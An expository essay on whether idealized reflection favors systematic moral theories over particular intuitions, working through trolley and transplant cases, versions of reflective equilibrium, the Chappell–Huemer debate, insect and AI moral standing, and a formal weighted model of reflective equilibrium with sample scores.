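# Does idealized reflection favor systematic moral theories over particular moral intuitions?

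## What is the conflict between moral theories and moral intuitions?

People hold moral beliefs about particular acts, such as that a doctor may not kill one patient for his organs, or that a bystander may steer a runaway trolley away from a crowd. They also accept general claims, such as that it is worse when more people die. These two kinds of belief regularly conflict, and anyone who notices a conflict has to give something up. In practice, people decide what to give up with too little time and information, and often with a stake in the answer. Much of moral theory therefore asks about *idealized reflection*, the thinking a person would do with full information, no errors of reasoning and as much time as needed. Some philosophers expect that a person reflecting this way would accept a systematic theory, such as utilitarianism, and discard most of the judgments about cases that conflict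 with it. Others expect that the person would keep those judgments and reject the theories.

### Three cases

*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* (Andrade, 2019) traces the standard example, the trolley problem, to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who used it in 1967 to test intuitions against several moral doctrines. Later writers added more versions. In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Footbridge*, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Transplant*, a surgeon has five dying patients who each need an organ. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and declines when the surgeon asks him to give up his organs. The surgeon could still cut him up and save the five.

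In each case, either one person dies or five do. If the right act is whatever saves the most lives, the agent should throw the switch, push the man, and operate. These acts are required, not just permitted, because holding back would let four more people die than necessary. A utilitarian can object that a real surgeon who did this would frighten people away from hospitals and lead to more deaths in the end. The usual reply is to stipulate that nobody will ever find out, and ask again whether the surgeon should operate.

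Most people's intuitions do not follow the arithmetic. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) wrote that everyone she had asked about Transplant said the surgeon may not proceed. She was reporting her own conversations and did not say how many people she had asked. For Switch, where the choice falls to a bystander, she reported only her own feeling that he may intervene. Everyone she asked did say that the trolley's driver may turn it, but the driver will himself run over the five if he does nothing.

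In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers to the two trolley cases from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51 percent in Footbridge, and support was higher for Switch in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men, so the ranking of the two cases is more reliable than the exact percentages. Philosophers are more reluctant to push. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 survey of the profession shows that 63 percent accepted or leaned toward switching and 13 percent toward not switching, while 22 percent favored pushing and 56 percent opposed it. Many people who would throw the switch would not push the man, and the number of lives at stake cannot explain the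 difference, because it is the same in both cases.

Even Switch fits the theory less well than it seems to. The theory requires the bystander to divert the trolley, because doing so saves the most lives. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports that 70 percent of participants judged diverting it acceptable, but only 36 percent agreed when asked whether it was required.

### What conflicts with what

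A *particular intuition* here means a judgment that an act in a specific case is right or wrong, held without being inferred from a principle. Philosophers often use "intuition" more broadly. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, counts any moral judgment that does not result from inference. He adds that a person may need to study a complicated case for a long time before forming an intuition about it, as with a complicated painting. He also notes that theory can influence intuitions, since years of commitment to a doctrine can change what seems obvious to a person.

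A *considered judgment* is a moral judgment made under conditions that favor getting it right. The phrase comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up his conditions as ability, opportunity and desire. The judge must be well enough informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must not stand to gain from the result. Someone waiting for a kidney, for example, is badly placed to make a considered judgment about Transplant. Considered judgments and intuitions overlap, but a person can reach a considered judgment by inference and can have an intuition in a panic.

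A *principle* is a general moral claim that implies verdicts about many cases, and a *systematic theory* derives its verdicts from one principle or a few connected ones. The standard example is *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. "Save the most lives" roughly captures this view when the people have equally good lives ahead of them. *Deontology* is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better result, typically because they violate a right or a duty. A deontologist can refuse to operate in Transplant and still agree that five deaths are worse than one. Deontology can also be systematic. Kant tried to derive duties from a single supreme principle, and McMahan cites him and Hobbes as models of philosophers who begin with theory and only then turn to cases.

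The conflict is between moral convictions at different levels of generality, rather than between intuition and reason, because intuitions can be general too. Hardly anyone relies on an argument to believe that suffering is bad. McMahan makes a similar point about the belief that killing a person is generally wrong. It is an intuition for someone who finds it immediately compelling, but a conclusion for someone who generalized it from a series of cases or deduced it from God's commands. The utilitarian's starting point, that well-being matters and matters equally whoever has it, usually rests on the same sort of immediate conviction as the critic's verdict on the surgeon. The utilitarian therefore owes some reason for trusting the more general convictions over the particular ones.

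One argument for trusting moral theories over intuitions draws on science. Physics has overturned many beliefs about matter and motion that seemed beyond doubt, and educated people accept the correction. McMahan grants the parallel but notes that physical theories have authority because they allow prediction and control, whereas philosophers do not even agree on what would count as support for a moral theory. A moral theory is therefore rarely strong enough to make it rational to give up a compelling intuition about a case. Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, took the opposite view in a 1974 passage that McMahan quotes. Singer wrote that if our judgments about cases probably derive from discarded religions and the customs of vanished societies, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments." McMahan concedes that weakness in the theories is no reason to trust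 the intuitions, since both could be poor guides.

Particular intuitions can also conflict with principles other than utilitarianism. Foot had proposed that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which explains why the surgeon must not operate. Thomson applied this principle to the bystander, who kills one if he throws the switch and lets five die if he does nothing. By Foot's principle, he may not throw it. Thomson thought that he may, so she rejected the principle. She also tested the claim that killing five is worse than killing one. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them for an inheritance, and he now repents. If he lets them die, he will have killed five, and if he operates, he will have killed only one. Thomson thought he clearly still may not operate, and concluded that the claim, even if true, does not settle what he may do.

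More than twenty years later, Thomson changed her mind about Switch. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs her 2008 argument, which supposes that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. He is not morally required to do so. But if he would refuse to give up his own life, he cannot decently make the man on the side track give up his. If he would have been willing, the other man has still not consented, and the bystander may permissibly do nothing instead. Either way, he may not turn the trolley onto the other man, so the case no longer counts against Foot's principle.

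Shaver thinks the inference fails. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives may be in no position to feel entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail, but he still ought to do it because the reasons in favor are so much stronger. Shaver then considers repairing the inference with the principle that one may impose a burden on someone else only if one would have been obliged to bear it oneself. He replies that people are surer that the bystander may turn the trolley than they are of any such principle. The exchange shows that reflection can favor a principle over an intuition without favoring the maximization of well-being, since a very able philosopher thought about one case for decades, gave up her intuition for a principle, and ended up further from utilitarianism than she had been at the start.

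### What idealization adds

The three cases already specify who will die, who will live, and whether the young man agrees. Those seem to be the facts that matter, so more information about the cases would settle little. An idealized thinker has other advantages. She knows why people recoil from pushing the man, what the verdict on Switch would commit her to in many other cases, and how strong every argument on either side is. She also makes no mistakes when she reasons from all of this.

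Philosophers have long used such figures. Ideal-observer theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Hume and Adam Smith, explain right and wrong by the reactions of an informed and impartial spectator. Full-information theories of value hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian whose definition McMahan quotes, defined a wrong act as one forbidden by any moral code that all fully rational persons would tend to support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person revises judgments and principles until they agree. Ideally, she would consider all plausible principles and all the arguments for them, though Rawls doubted anyone could finish doing so. Coherent extrapolated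 volition, a proposal for AI systems, applies a similar idealization to humanity as a whole.

One argument for deferring to an idealized self, even though no such person exists, starts from how people ordinarily correct their judgments. A woman condemns the surgeon, then learns that the young man had volunteered, and takes back at least part of her judgment because, by her own standards, it rested on a mistake. Her idealized self has made every correction of that sort, so its verdicts have a claim on her that a stranger's orders would lack. Brandt argues that if "wrong" means what the code of fully rational people would forbid, there is no further question whether their code is right about what is wrong.

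McMahan finds this second answer hard to accept. Fully rational people might prefer whatever code made them most comfortable, and nothing in the definition prevents that code from neglecting beings who are not rational, such as animals. Requiring the choosers to recognize everyone's moral status would not fix this, because the definition was supposed to explain morality without presupposing it. The argument from correction also has a limit. It works well for errors that a person would admit on seeing them, but long reflection can also end in something like a conversion, in which a person comes to see the world as Marx or Nietzsche did and drops most of the beliefs she began with. It is much less clear that her present self should regard that outcome as an improved version of her own judgment.

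### Three claims in one

The statement that idealized reflection favors systematic theories can be a prediction, a norm or a claim about truth. As a prediction, it means that people who reflected under ideal conditions would arrive at a systematic view. As a norm, it means that they ought to, and that anyone who ended with a set of unconnected verdicts would have reflected badly. As a claim about truth, it means that a systematic view is more likely to be correct than an unsystematic one. Writers easily shift between these meanings, though each could hold without the others. People might systematize only because they like order, in which case the prediction would be true but would give no one a reason to systematize. Someone might favor a few clear principles because a society needs rules its members can learn, without supposing that moral truth is simple. And moral truth might be perfectly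 systematic even if no one could discover it through reflection.

The claims also need different evidence. The prediction is partly about psychology, and the closest thing to a test is whether people who reflect on ethics for a living have converged, which they have not. In the survey figures from PhilPeople, where respondents could endorse more than one answer, 32 percent leaned toward deontology, 31 percent toward consequentialism (the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs) and 37 percent toward virtue ethics, which puts character first. On a separate question, 55 percent favored generalism, the view that morality depends on moral principles, and 34 percent favored particularism, which denies it. This is weak evidence about the ideal case, because most respondents were not specialists in ethics and none had unlimited time. No survey could establish the norm or the claim about truth.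 The norm needs an argument about what reflection is for, and the claim about truth needs some reason to think that morality has a simple structure.

Whether a prediction about idealized reflection can settle a moral question depends on what makes moral claims true. If wrongness consists in what idealized people would reject, as Brandt defines it, then correctly predicting their verdict on the surgeon settles whether he acts wrongly. If his act is right or wrong regardless of what anyone would come to think, the prediction matters only to the extent that idealized reflection is a reliable guide, which has to be shown.

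Utilitarian systematizers such as Singer and R. M. Hare hold that proper moral thinking leads us to promote well-being, and that contrary intuitions about cases cannot override this aim. Rossian pluralists, who follow W. D. Ross, expect reflection to end with several basic duties that have no fixed ranking. Each duty always has some weight but can be outweighed. Particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, hold that sound moral judgment does not depend on true principles. Others think the outcome depends on how reflection is set up. They can appeal to Michael DePaul's distinction between a conservative form of reflection and a radical one that lets a person abandon the judgments she started from.

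## How do narrow and wide reflective equilibrium settle the conflict?

When a principle conflicts with a verdict about a case, moral philosophers mostly rely on *reflective equilibrium*, a term for both the method of revising the two until they agree and the resulting state. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method for logic, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). He argued that rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept justify each other, a circle he considered virtuous. Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it, and Norman Daniels later gave it the form that most writers now discuss.

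### The procedure

The course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) describes the simplest version of the method. A person starts with her moral judgments, discards the ones she has reason to distrust, and looks for principles that would yield the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them, and repeats this until no conflicts remain.

For the discarding step, Rawls required the judge to be informed, calm and disinterested. The handout adds that she should drop judgments that are hesitant or change over time. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), objects to dropping hesitant judgments. Suppose principles P and Q each yield verdicts on the same ten cases. A person hesitantly agrees with all ten of P's verdicts but accepts only one of Q's, of which she is certain. If she discards her hesitant judgments before comparing the principles,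 Q will fit better because it matches the only judgment she has left. Knight thinks that ten weak convictions might outweigh a strong one, and that the person should find out by reflecting. His objection matters here because people tend to be confident in their verdicts on vivid cases such as Transplant. Discarding hesitant judgments keeps those verdicts and removes weaker ones that might have supported a theory.

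The method gives no rule for settling a conflict between a principle and a judgment. In such cases, Rawls wrote, "we have a choice." The handout considers choosing arbitrarily, choosing what seems most plausible, and choosing what really is most plausible. An arbitrary choice would justify nothing, and someone trying to choose what really is most plausible can only go by what seems most plausible to her. So in practice she compares how plausible the principle and the judgment seem after she has thought about both.

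The method does rule out treating either theories or intuitions as beyond question. Rawls called firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, "provisional fixed points." A principle that contradicts one of them needs strong support elsewhere, but he held that no judgment, however general or specific, is in principle immune to revision. He even allowed that a person might want to change her judgments after finding principles that fit them perfectly. For example, she might discover that her views about who deserves punishment closely follow how much she likes the offender.

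### Transplant in narrow equilibrium

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match the judgments she already has and changes those judgments only to smooth out irregularities. Rawls and Daniels described this version without endorsing it.

Suppose someone judges that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate. She knows the facts, is calm, does not need a kidney, and would give the same answer next week, so her judgment passes every filter. She then considers the principle that one should always save the most lives. It fits her view of Switch and of many ordinary decisions, such as where to send an ambulance. But it would also require her to accept the operation and the push in Footbridge. She rejects it because that would overturn some of her firmest judgments. She might replace it with Foot's principle, which forbids the operation but also forbids the bystander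 to throw the switch. If she was never very sure about Switch, she can change that judgment and stop there.

In narrow equilibrium, theory can overturn a case judgment only if the judgment is weak or isolated. This does not always favor cases over theories, because considered judgments can be general. Someone whose firmest conviction from the start is that only well-being matters could reach narrow equilibrium as a utilitarian. The method preserves whatever a person was surest of when she began, and that can be mistaken. For example, many people feel that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that such people could bring their judgments into equilibrium with a principle that licenses this fallacy. Beisbart and Brun reply, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that probability theory gives these people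 grounds for rejecting that principle. However, probability theory can correct them only if the method includes it among the things their judgments must fit.

### Transplant in wide equilibrium

In *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person considers rival principles, including ones that fit her judgments badly, and the arguments for and against them. She also draws on background theories about morality or other subjects, such as psychology or personal identity. Knight notes that she may end up favoring the principles that go with the most plausible background theories, however badly they fit her initial judgments. There is then no limit on how far a theory can overturn her judgments about cases, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even the most elegant theory has no effect on the equilibrium if it doesn't convince her.

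In Transplant, she would have to consider one argument from Caspar Hare's variation on Footbridge, which an online textbook on utilitarianism describes in its *Introduction* to moral methodology. Six people are shut in suitcases, five on the track and one on the footbridge, and nobody knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so all six have reason to want it done. Someone who accepts this might ask why it should matter if the positions become known. But in Transplant the young man already knows that he is the healthy one, and he has refused. The argument applies to the surgeon only if knowing who will lose and hearing him refuse make no difference to what the surgeon may do. A person who condemned the surgeon because the young man refused will reject that premise.

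The theory of action is also relevant, because Foot's principle depends on a distinction between killing and letting die. Most people say that a doctor who unplugs a dying patient's life support lets the patient die, but they are more likely to say that a gangster who sneaks into the hospital and unplugs an informant kills him, although the physical act is the same. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that no general version of the distinction can have the moral importance that deontologists give it. If she finds Bennett convincing, she loses the principle that supported her verdict on the surgeon. She can still keep the verdict and look for another principle, perhaps one about using a person's body without his consent. Wide equilibrium challenges her judgment much more than narrow equilibrium did, but whether she keeps it depends on which arguments persuade her.

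### Support that counts twice

Background theories can correct a person's moral judgments only if they do not rest on those same judgments. Daniels therefore added an *independence constraint*: the set of judgments that constrains the background theories and the set that constrains the principles should have "interesting, nontrivial portions" that do not overlap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. He then offers what looks like further support for the principle. Nobody should be very badly off except through a genuine choice of their own, and people are never responsible for their choices. When asked why people are never responsible, he answers that otherwise some could justly be very badly off. His theory of responsibility adds no support for his principle,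 because it rests on the conviction he began with. The same would be true if someone defended her verdict on the surgeon with a theory of bodily ownership that she accepted only because of that verdict.

D. W. Haslett, a critic of the method, complained that the constraint encourages people to hold back some judgments so that they can count as independent later. Knight answers that it only prevents people from using the same judgment twice. A harder problem, described in the handout, is that the principles in equilibrium are supposed to yield all of a person's considered judgments, so it is unclear which of those judgments do not constrain the principles. The constraint is easiest to apply when a different kind of evidence supports the background theory, as with probability theory. Theories about persons or the purpose of morality, which are the ones most often used in disputes about utilitarianism,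 are more likely to depend on moral convictions.

### How much the starting point counts

Supporters of wide equilibrium disagree about whether a person's initial judgments deserve special protection. In DePaul's conservative version, she revises them only to remove incoherence, and her initial degrees of commitment determine which ones she gives up. DePaul remarked that a machine could perhaps do the rest once those commitments were known. He objected that the conservative version assumes people start with as much of the truth about morality as they will ever have. His radical version lets her change any judgment if reflection leads her to, however committed to it she was.

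Knight defends the radical version and adopts DePaul's further suggestion that reflection should include experiences as well as arguments. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women to correct for his narrow upbringing. This makes the outcome of idealized reflection much harder to predict, because it depends on which experiences a person has as well as how they reason.

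Elgin gives judgments with some initial plausibility a modest advantage, "a presumption in their favor," because someone can make a set of beliefs coherent just by ignoring whatever does not fit. She accepts that good reasons can overturn these judgments, even reasons that had no plausibility at the start. In practice, her view differs from DePaul's only when the arguments are close. If the case for letting the surgeon operate is about as strong as the case against, someone who follows Elgin will keep her original verdict, whereas someone who follows DePaul has no reason to favor it just because she held it first.

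Beisbart and Brun point out that there must be some limit on how a person revises her judgments, because otherwise she could pick any theory she liked and change all her judgments to match. They propose the weak requirement that revisions must not change the subject. For example, a view on which promises have no force at all would hardly count as a theory of promises. Utilitarianism easily meets this requirement, because a person who decides that the surgeon should operate has changed her mind about what is right but is still making a judgment about what is right.

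### Brandt's objection

All of these versions start from what a person believes, and Brandt argued that believing a moral claim is no reason to think it true. He asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" In his view, coherence can make a set of beliefs more credible only if some of them were credible to begin with, as reports of observations are, and he thought that even firm moral convictions were not.

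The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes mainly from the process. A person identifies her considered judgments, learns more about them, and may change them as she examines principles that would account for them. This is a good answer to the charge that reflective equilibrium only tidies up prejudices. It also explains why someone who has considered every serious argument about the surgeon is usually better placed to judge the case than someone who has considered none. But Scanlon's reply works only if some of the judgments had some credibility from the start, because otherwise careful examination would only make them consistent.

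The philosopher Folke Tersman brings in beliefs about which judgments are reliable. He is responding to Singer, who argues that evolution, rather than any morally relevant difference, explains why people react so differently to Switch and Footbridge. Tersman replies that a person can add this explanation to her background theories and then exclude or revise the judgments it discredits. His proposal also helps answer Brandt, because a system that includes a well-supported account of why its judgments are reliable is more than a coherent story. But such an account is hard to support. Psychologists can show that frightened people misjudge distances because they can measure the distances, but nobody has an independent record of the moral facts for testing whether frightened people also misjudge surgeons.

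Beisbart and Brun accept Brandt's premise that coherence cannot create credibility out of nothing. They hold that some of the judgments that survive reflection must have some credibility of their own, though none needs enough to be justified without support from the others. They think this condition is usually met because people are moderately good at telling which of their beliefs deserve trust, and that anyone who is not a skeptic about justification must assume this. This seems the best of the replies, but it is incomplete, because Beisbart and Brun assume without showing that coherence can raise weak credibility to the level that justification requires. Brandt's objection also does not favor utilitarianism, which itself starts from a firm conviction.

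### One method, opposite results

Rawls used reflective equilibrium to argue against utilitarianism. He asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they would be in it. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar device and reached a utilitarian result, because someone with an equal chance of being anyone would do best to maximize overall well-being. Rawls's veil also hides the probabilities, and he argued that people behind it would give priority to the worst-off. In wide equilibrium, a person can use devices of this kind only if they fit her considered judgments, so the veil alone cannot settle which version she should use. Someone who is as sure as Rawls that religious intolerance is unjust, even where it would raise total well-being, has a reason to prefer his version. But if that were the only reason for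 hiding the probabilities, the veil would give his principles no support beyond the judgment itself. Daniels argued that Rawls also had a theory of the person and a theory of morality's role in society, and that neither was simply a restatement of the judgments behind his principles.

More recently, Michael Huemer and Richard Yetter Chappell have disagreed about which view the method favors. Huemer thinks utilitarianism faces too many counterexamples, backed by intuitions too strong and widespread, for the theory to be justified overall. Chappell quotes this objection in *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) and argues that something close to utilitarianism is easier to bring into equilibrium with common sense than any deontological rival. He thinks the theory's conflict with intuition is shallow compared with the deep problems its rivals face.

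Chappell suggests that people who condemn the surgeon are reacting to recklessness, which utilitarians can condemn too. In real life, a surgeon who killed a patient for his organs would be extraordinarily reckless, since he could not know that nobody would find out or that the transplants would succeed. But if the surgeon had perfectly reliable assurance that all would go well, Chappell has no trouble endorsing the operation when he vividly imagines the five people who would otherwise die and guards against favoring the status quo.

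The stipulation of secrecy is strange, since, as Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* points out, many other people would help with the operation. Readers' doubts about it may affect their verdicts. But recklessness explains only part of the pattern of intuitions. The bystander in Switch also acts on a prediction that could go wrong, and most people still approve. To explain why so many fewer approve in Footbridge, Chappell would have to show that they think pushing the man is much less likely to work, or that something else is distorting their judgment. His own change of mind after careful reflection is some evidence, but it comes from one person who already finds the theory attractive.

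Chappell's case against deontology appeals to more general intuitions. He argues that deontologists protect those who happen to be well off already, since only luck determined that the five patients' organs failed and the young man's did not. He adds that deontologists must sometimes hope that other people act wrongly, because an impartial onlooker should want one death rather than five. Above all, he finds it "completely wild" to claim that keeping a deathbed promise could matter more than many innocent lives. He thinks convictions about what matters should carry more weight than verdicts about which acts are called "wrong."

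A commenter on the essay asked whether this was just an incredulous stare, which a deontologist could return. Chappell replied that deontologists usually talk about what is right rather than what is important, and that their claims sound much worse when restated in terms of importance. The restatement is the weak point, because a deontologist can agree that five lives matter more than one and still deny that this settles what the surgeon may do to the young man. The textbook on utilitarianism describes such a view, on which people must sometimes respect what is valuable rather than promote it. A moderate deontologist can also agree that saving many lives outweighs a deathbed promise. The objection about hoping for wrongdoing is harder to avoid, because it uses only the deontologist's own claims about what is wrong and which outcome is better.

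Huemer's argument has a different weakness, because it relies on the number of counterexamples. Many of them follow the pattern Chappell describes, where we are asked to suppose that an act that usually has terrible effects has none. If the same reaction is behind all of them, ten such cases are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The intuitions are also less widespread than one might expect, since about half of the visitors in the 42-country study endorsed pushing the man in Footbridge. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, parodies Huemer by imagining someone who rejects demand curves because they have implications he finds absurd, such as that minimum wages cause unemployment and rent control causes shortages. The parody shows that a long list of unwelcome implications need not refute a principle with good independent support. But demand curves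 can be tested against what people buy, and utilitarianism has no comparable test. Huemer himself, in a chapter quoted by the economics site Econlib, grants that utilitarianism "is not a crazy view" and says that he grows more sympathetic to it over time.

Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, they should retrace their steps to find where they diverged. Chappell and Huemer know the same theories and discuss the same cases, but they disagree about how much a firm verdict on a particular act should count against a general conviction about what matters. The method allows both answers, and Rawls accepted that even one person might have more than one equilibrium available. The textbook, which argues for utilitarianism, concedes that there is "no neutral, non-question-begging answer" to such conflicts and that philosophical temperament will likely influence which answer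 people choose, but adds that the two answers need not be equally correct. If temperament still matters after unlimited reflection, two idealized thinkers could both follow the method perfectly and disagree about the surgeon.

### Insects, machines and human priority

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) raise the same choice on a much larger scale in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They combine the principle that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain with the scientific claim that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. With about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive, their interests would together equal those of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population, and looking after them might be our highest priority. In one of the review's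 examples, a runaway trolley will kill either a colony of ten million ants or the reader's neighbor. If ants have the stated capacity, the colony counts for at least ten people.

The problem affects deontologists as well as utilitarians. Many deontologists accept that any being with a human-level capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon have that capacity. If they do, large numbers of them could have claims that compete with ours. Insects create a similar problem for theories of rights. *Ethics for a tragic world* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that if insects are sentient, and sentience is enough for a strong right not to be harmed, then much of what humans do is seriously wrong.

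The difficulty remains even if we are uncertain whether insects feel anything. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, borrows from a novel the idea of insects engineered to feel intense joy for a few hours. He assumes that they have only a one in a thousand chance of being sentient and that each, if sentient, feels a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. He also assumes that the resources that sustain one person for a day could produce a hundred million of the insects. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the insects' expected pleasure equals that of 10,000 human lifetimes. Schwitzgebel's post gives the total as 1,000, but either figure far exceeds the one life those resources would sustain. He invites readers who find the conclusion wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

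Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that the principles imply a radical demotion of humanity. One of them is tempted to accept that humans do not deserve their usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this. In narrow equilibrium we would have to give up the principles, because few of our initial convictions are as secure as the priority of human beings. Wide equilibrium allows an objection to that conviction. Rawls excluded judgments from people who stand to gain by them, and every human being stands to gain from human priority. The same objection does not apply to the verdict on Transplant, that the surgeon may not kill his patient. Applying Rawls's filter strictly would go too far, since it would disqualify all of us from judging whether humans deserve priority. But our stake in the answer is still a good reason to give the apparent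 absurdity of demoting humanity less weight than the verdict on Transplant.

That does not mean the principles should override the intuition. Most people who find it plausible that concern should be proportional to sentience are thinking of humans and familiar animals, and have never considered adding up 10<sup>19</sup> tiny amounts of feeling. They can still believe that an insect's pain matters while rejecting the assumption that enough insects must outweigh any number of people. But rejecting it only to protect human priority would repeat the mistake that Daniels's constraint is meant to prevent, so they need a separate reason to doubt that such small amounts add up this way.

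## How much depends on the weight given to system?

Chappell and Huemer disagree about how much a general conviction should count against a firm verdict, and most descriptions of reflective equilibrium leave that to the person reflecting. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents it with numerical weights in a formal model that a computer can run. In the model, a person assigns one weight to having few principles and another to keeping her initial beliefs. With the same starting beliefs and perfect reasoning, she can end up with a single principle or a list of separate verdicts, depending only on those weights.

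### How the model works

The model begins with a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of the sentences relevant to a topic and their negations. Arguments connect the sentences, so accepting one can require accepting or rejecting others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a fully consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and its *content* is everything that follows from it. Any sentence can serve as a principle, even a verdict about one case, so a person could adopt all her verdicts as her theory.

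Beisbart and colleagues score her position on three measures. *Account* is the fit between theory and commitments, *systematicity* is the degree to which few principles yield many verdicts, and *faithfulness* is the degree to which she has kept her initial commitments. The formulas are:

- Account: A = 1 − (a/N)²
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (f/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to a, and each consequence of the theory that she has not accepted adds 0.3. The number of principles in the theory is p, and the number of sentences in its content is c. Each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed adds 1 to f. New commitments do not reduce her faithfulness score. Because of the squaring, the first departure from a perfect score lowers it only a little,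 and later ones lower it more.

Her overall score is Z = α<sub>A</sub>A + α<sub>S</sub>S + α<sub>F</sub>F, where the three weights are not negative and add up to one.

She starts from her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She alternates between the two until neither changes. Z never falls and the pool is finite, so she always reaches a stopping point. That point may not be the *global optimum*, the position with the highest possible Z. A global optimum is a *full equilibrium* if her commitments exactly match the content of her theory.

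### Trolleys in the model

In a small example from Freivogel (2023), *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, a person believes that a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that the bystander in Switch may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push the man in Footbridge. The pool contains one more sentence, that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This sentence, which is close to Foot's principle, implies the person's verdicts on the judge and Footbridge but contradicts the verdict on Switch.

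With weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, she adopts the principle and changes her mind about Switch. She has reversed one of four sentences, and account and systematicity are both perfect, so Z = 1 − 0.10 × (1/4)², or about 0.99. She could instead keep her three verdicts and treat each as a principle. Together they imply that the general principle is false, so the theory has three principles and a content of four sentences. Its systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75, and Z is about 0.91. The list would score higher than the general principle only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

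However, giving systematicity a high weight does not favor utilitarianism in particular. Suppose the pool also contained the principle that one must always save the most lives. As a single principle, it would score just as well on systematicity, but it would overturn two of her verdicts (on the judge and on Footbridge), whereas the deontological principle like Foot's overturns only one. She therefore does better with the deontological principle at any positive weight on faithfulness. Someone who started out approving of the push would get the opposite result. The weights affect how many principles she ends up with, but the choice between equally simple theories depends on her starting judgments.

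### One starting point, three theories

Case C, a more abstract example from Beisbart and colleagues, has a wider range of outcomes. The pool has seven sentences, s1 to s7. If s1 is true, then s3, s4 and s5 are true and s6 is false. If s2 is true, then s5, s6 and s7 are true and s4 is false. So s1 and s2 cannot both be true. The person initially accepts s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. These are consistent, but none of them implies another, and no single principle covers them all.

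She could adopt s1 alone, which means reversing s6 and dropping s7. She could adopt s2 and s3 as two principles and reverse only s4. Or she could keep all five of her initial commitments and treat each as a principle. In each case, suppose she adjusts her commitments to match her theory exactly, so that account is 1. The table gives the scores that follow from the formulas, with the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues used the weights in the first Z column, and the other two columns change only the weights.

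| Theory | Initial commitments lost | S | F | Z at 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z at 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Z at 0.35, 0.02, 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s6, s7 | 1 | 0.918 | **0.992** | 0.976 | 0.949 |
| s2, s3 | s4 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 | **0.988** | 0.987 |
| s3 to s7 | none | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.902 | **0.993** |

As weight shifts from systematicity to faithfulness, the best theory goes from one principle to two and then to five, although her starting beliefs and the logic stay the same. Among these three positions, the single principle s1 is best when systematicity has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. The list of five is best when faithfulness has more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity. Between those ratios, the pair of principles is best.

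The ratios have no significance for real ethics, since they depend on this small set of sentences and on the formulas. If the penalties were not squared, for example, s1 would win as soon as systematicity outweighed faithfulness, and the list would win once faithfulness had more than three times the weight of systematicity. So two people who agreed on the weights could still disagree about the best theory because they measured simplicity differently.

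The weight on account matters as well. At weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, the pair of principles scores 0.987 with matching commitments, but 0.989 if she keeps s4, an exception that contradicts her theory. Keeping it scores higher because faithfulness outweighs account. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, because they require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

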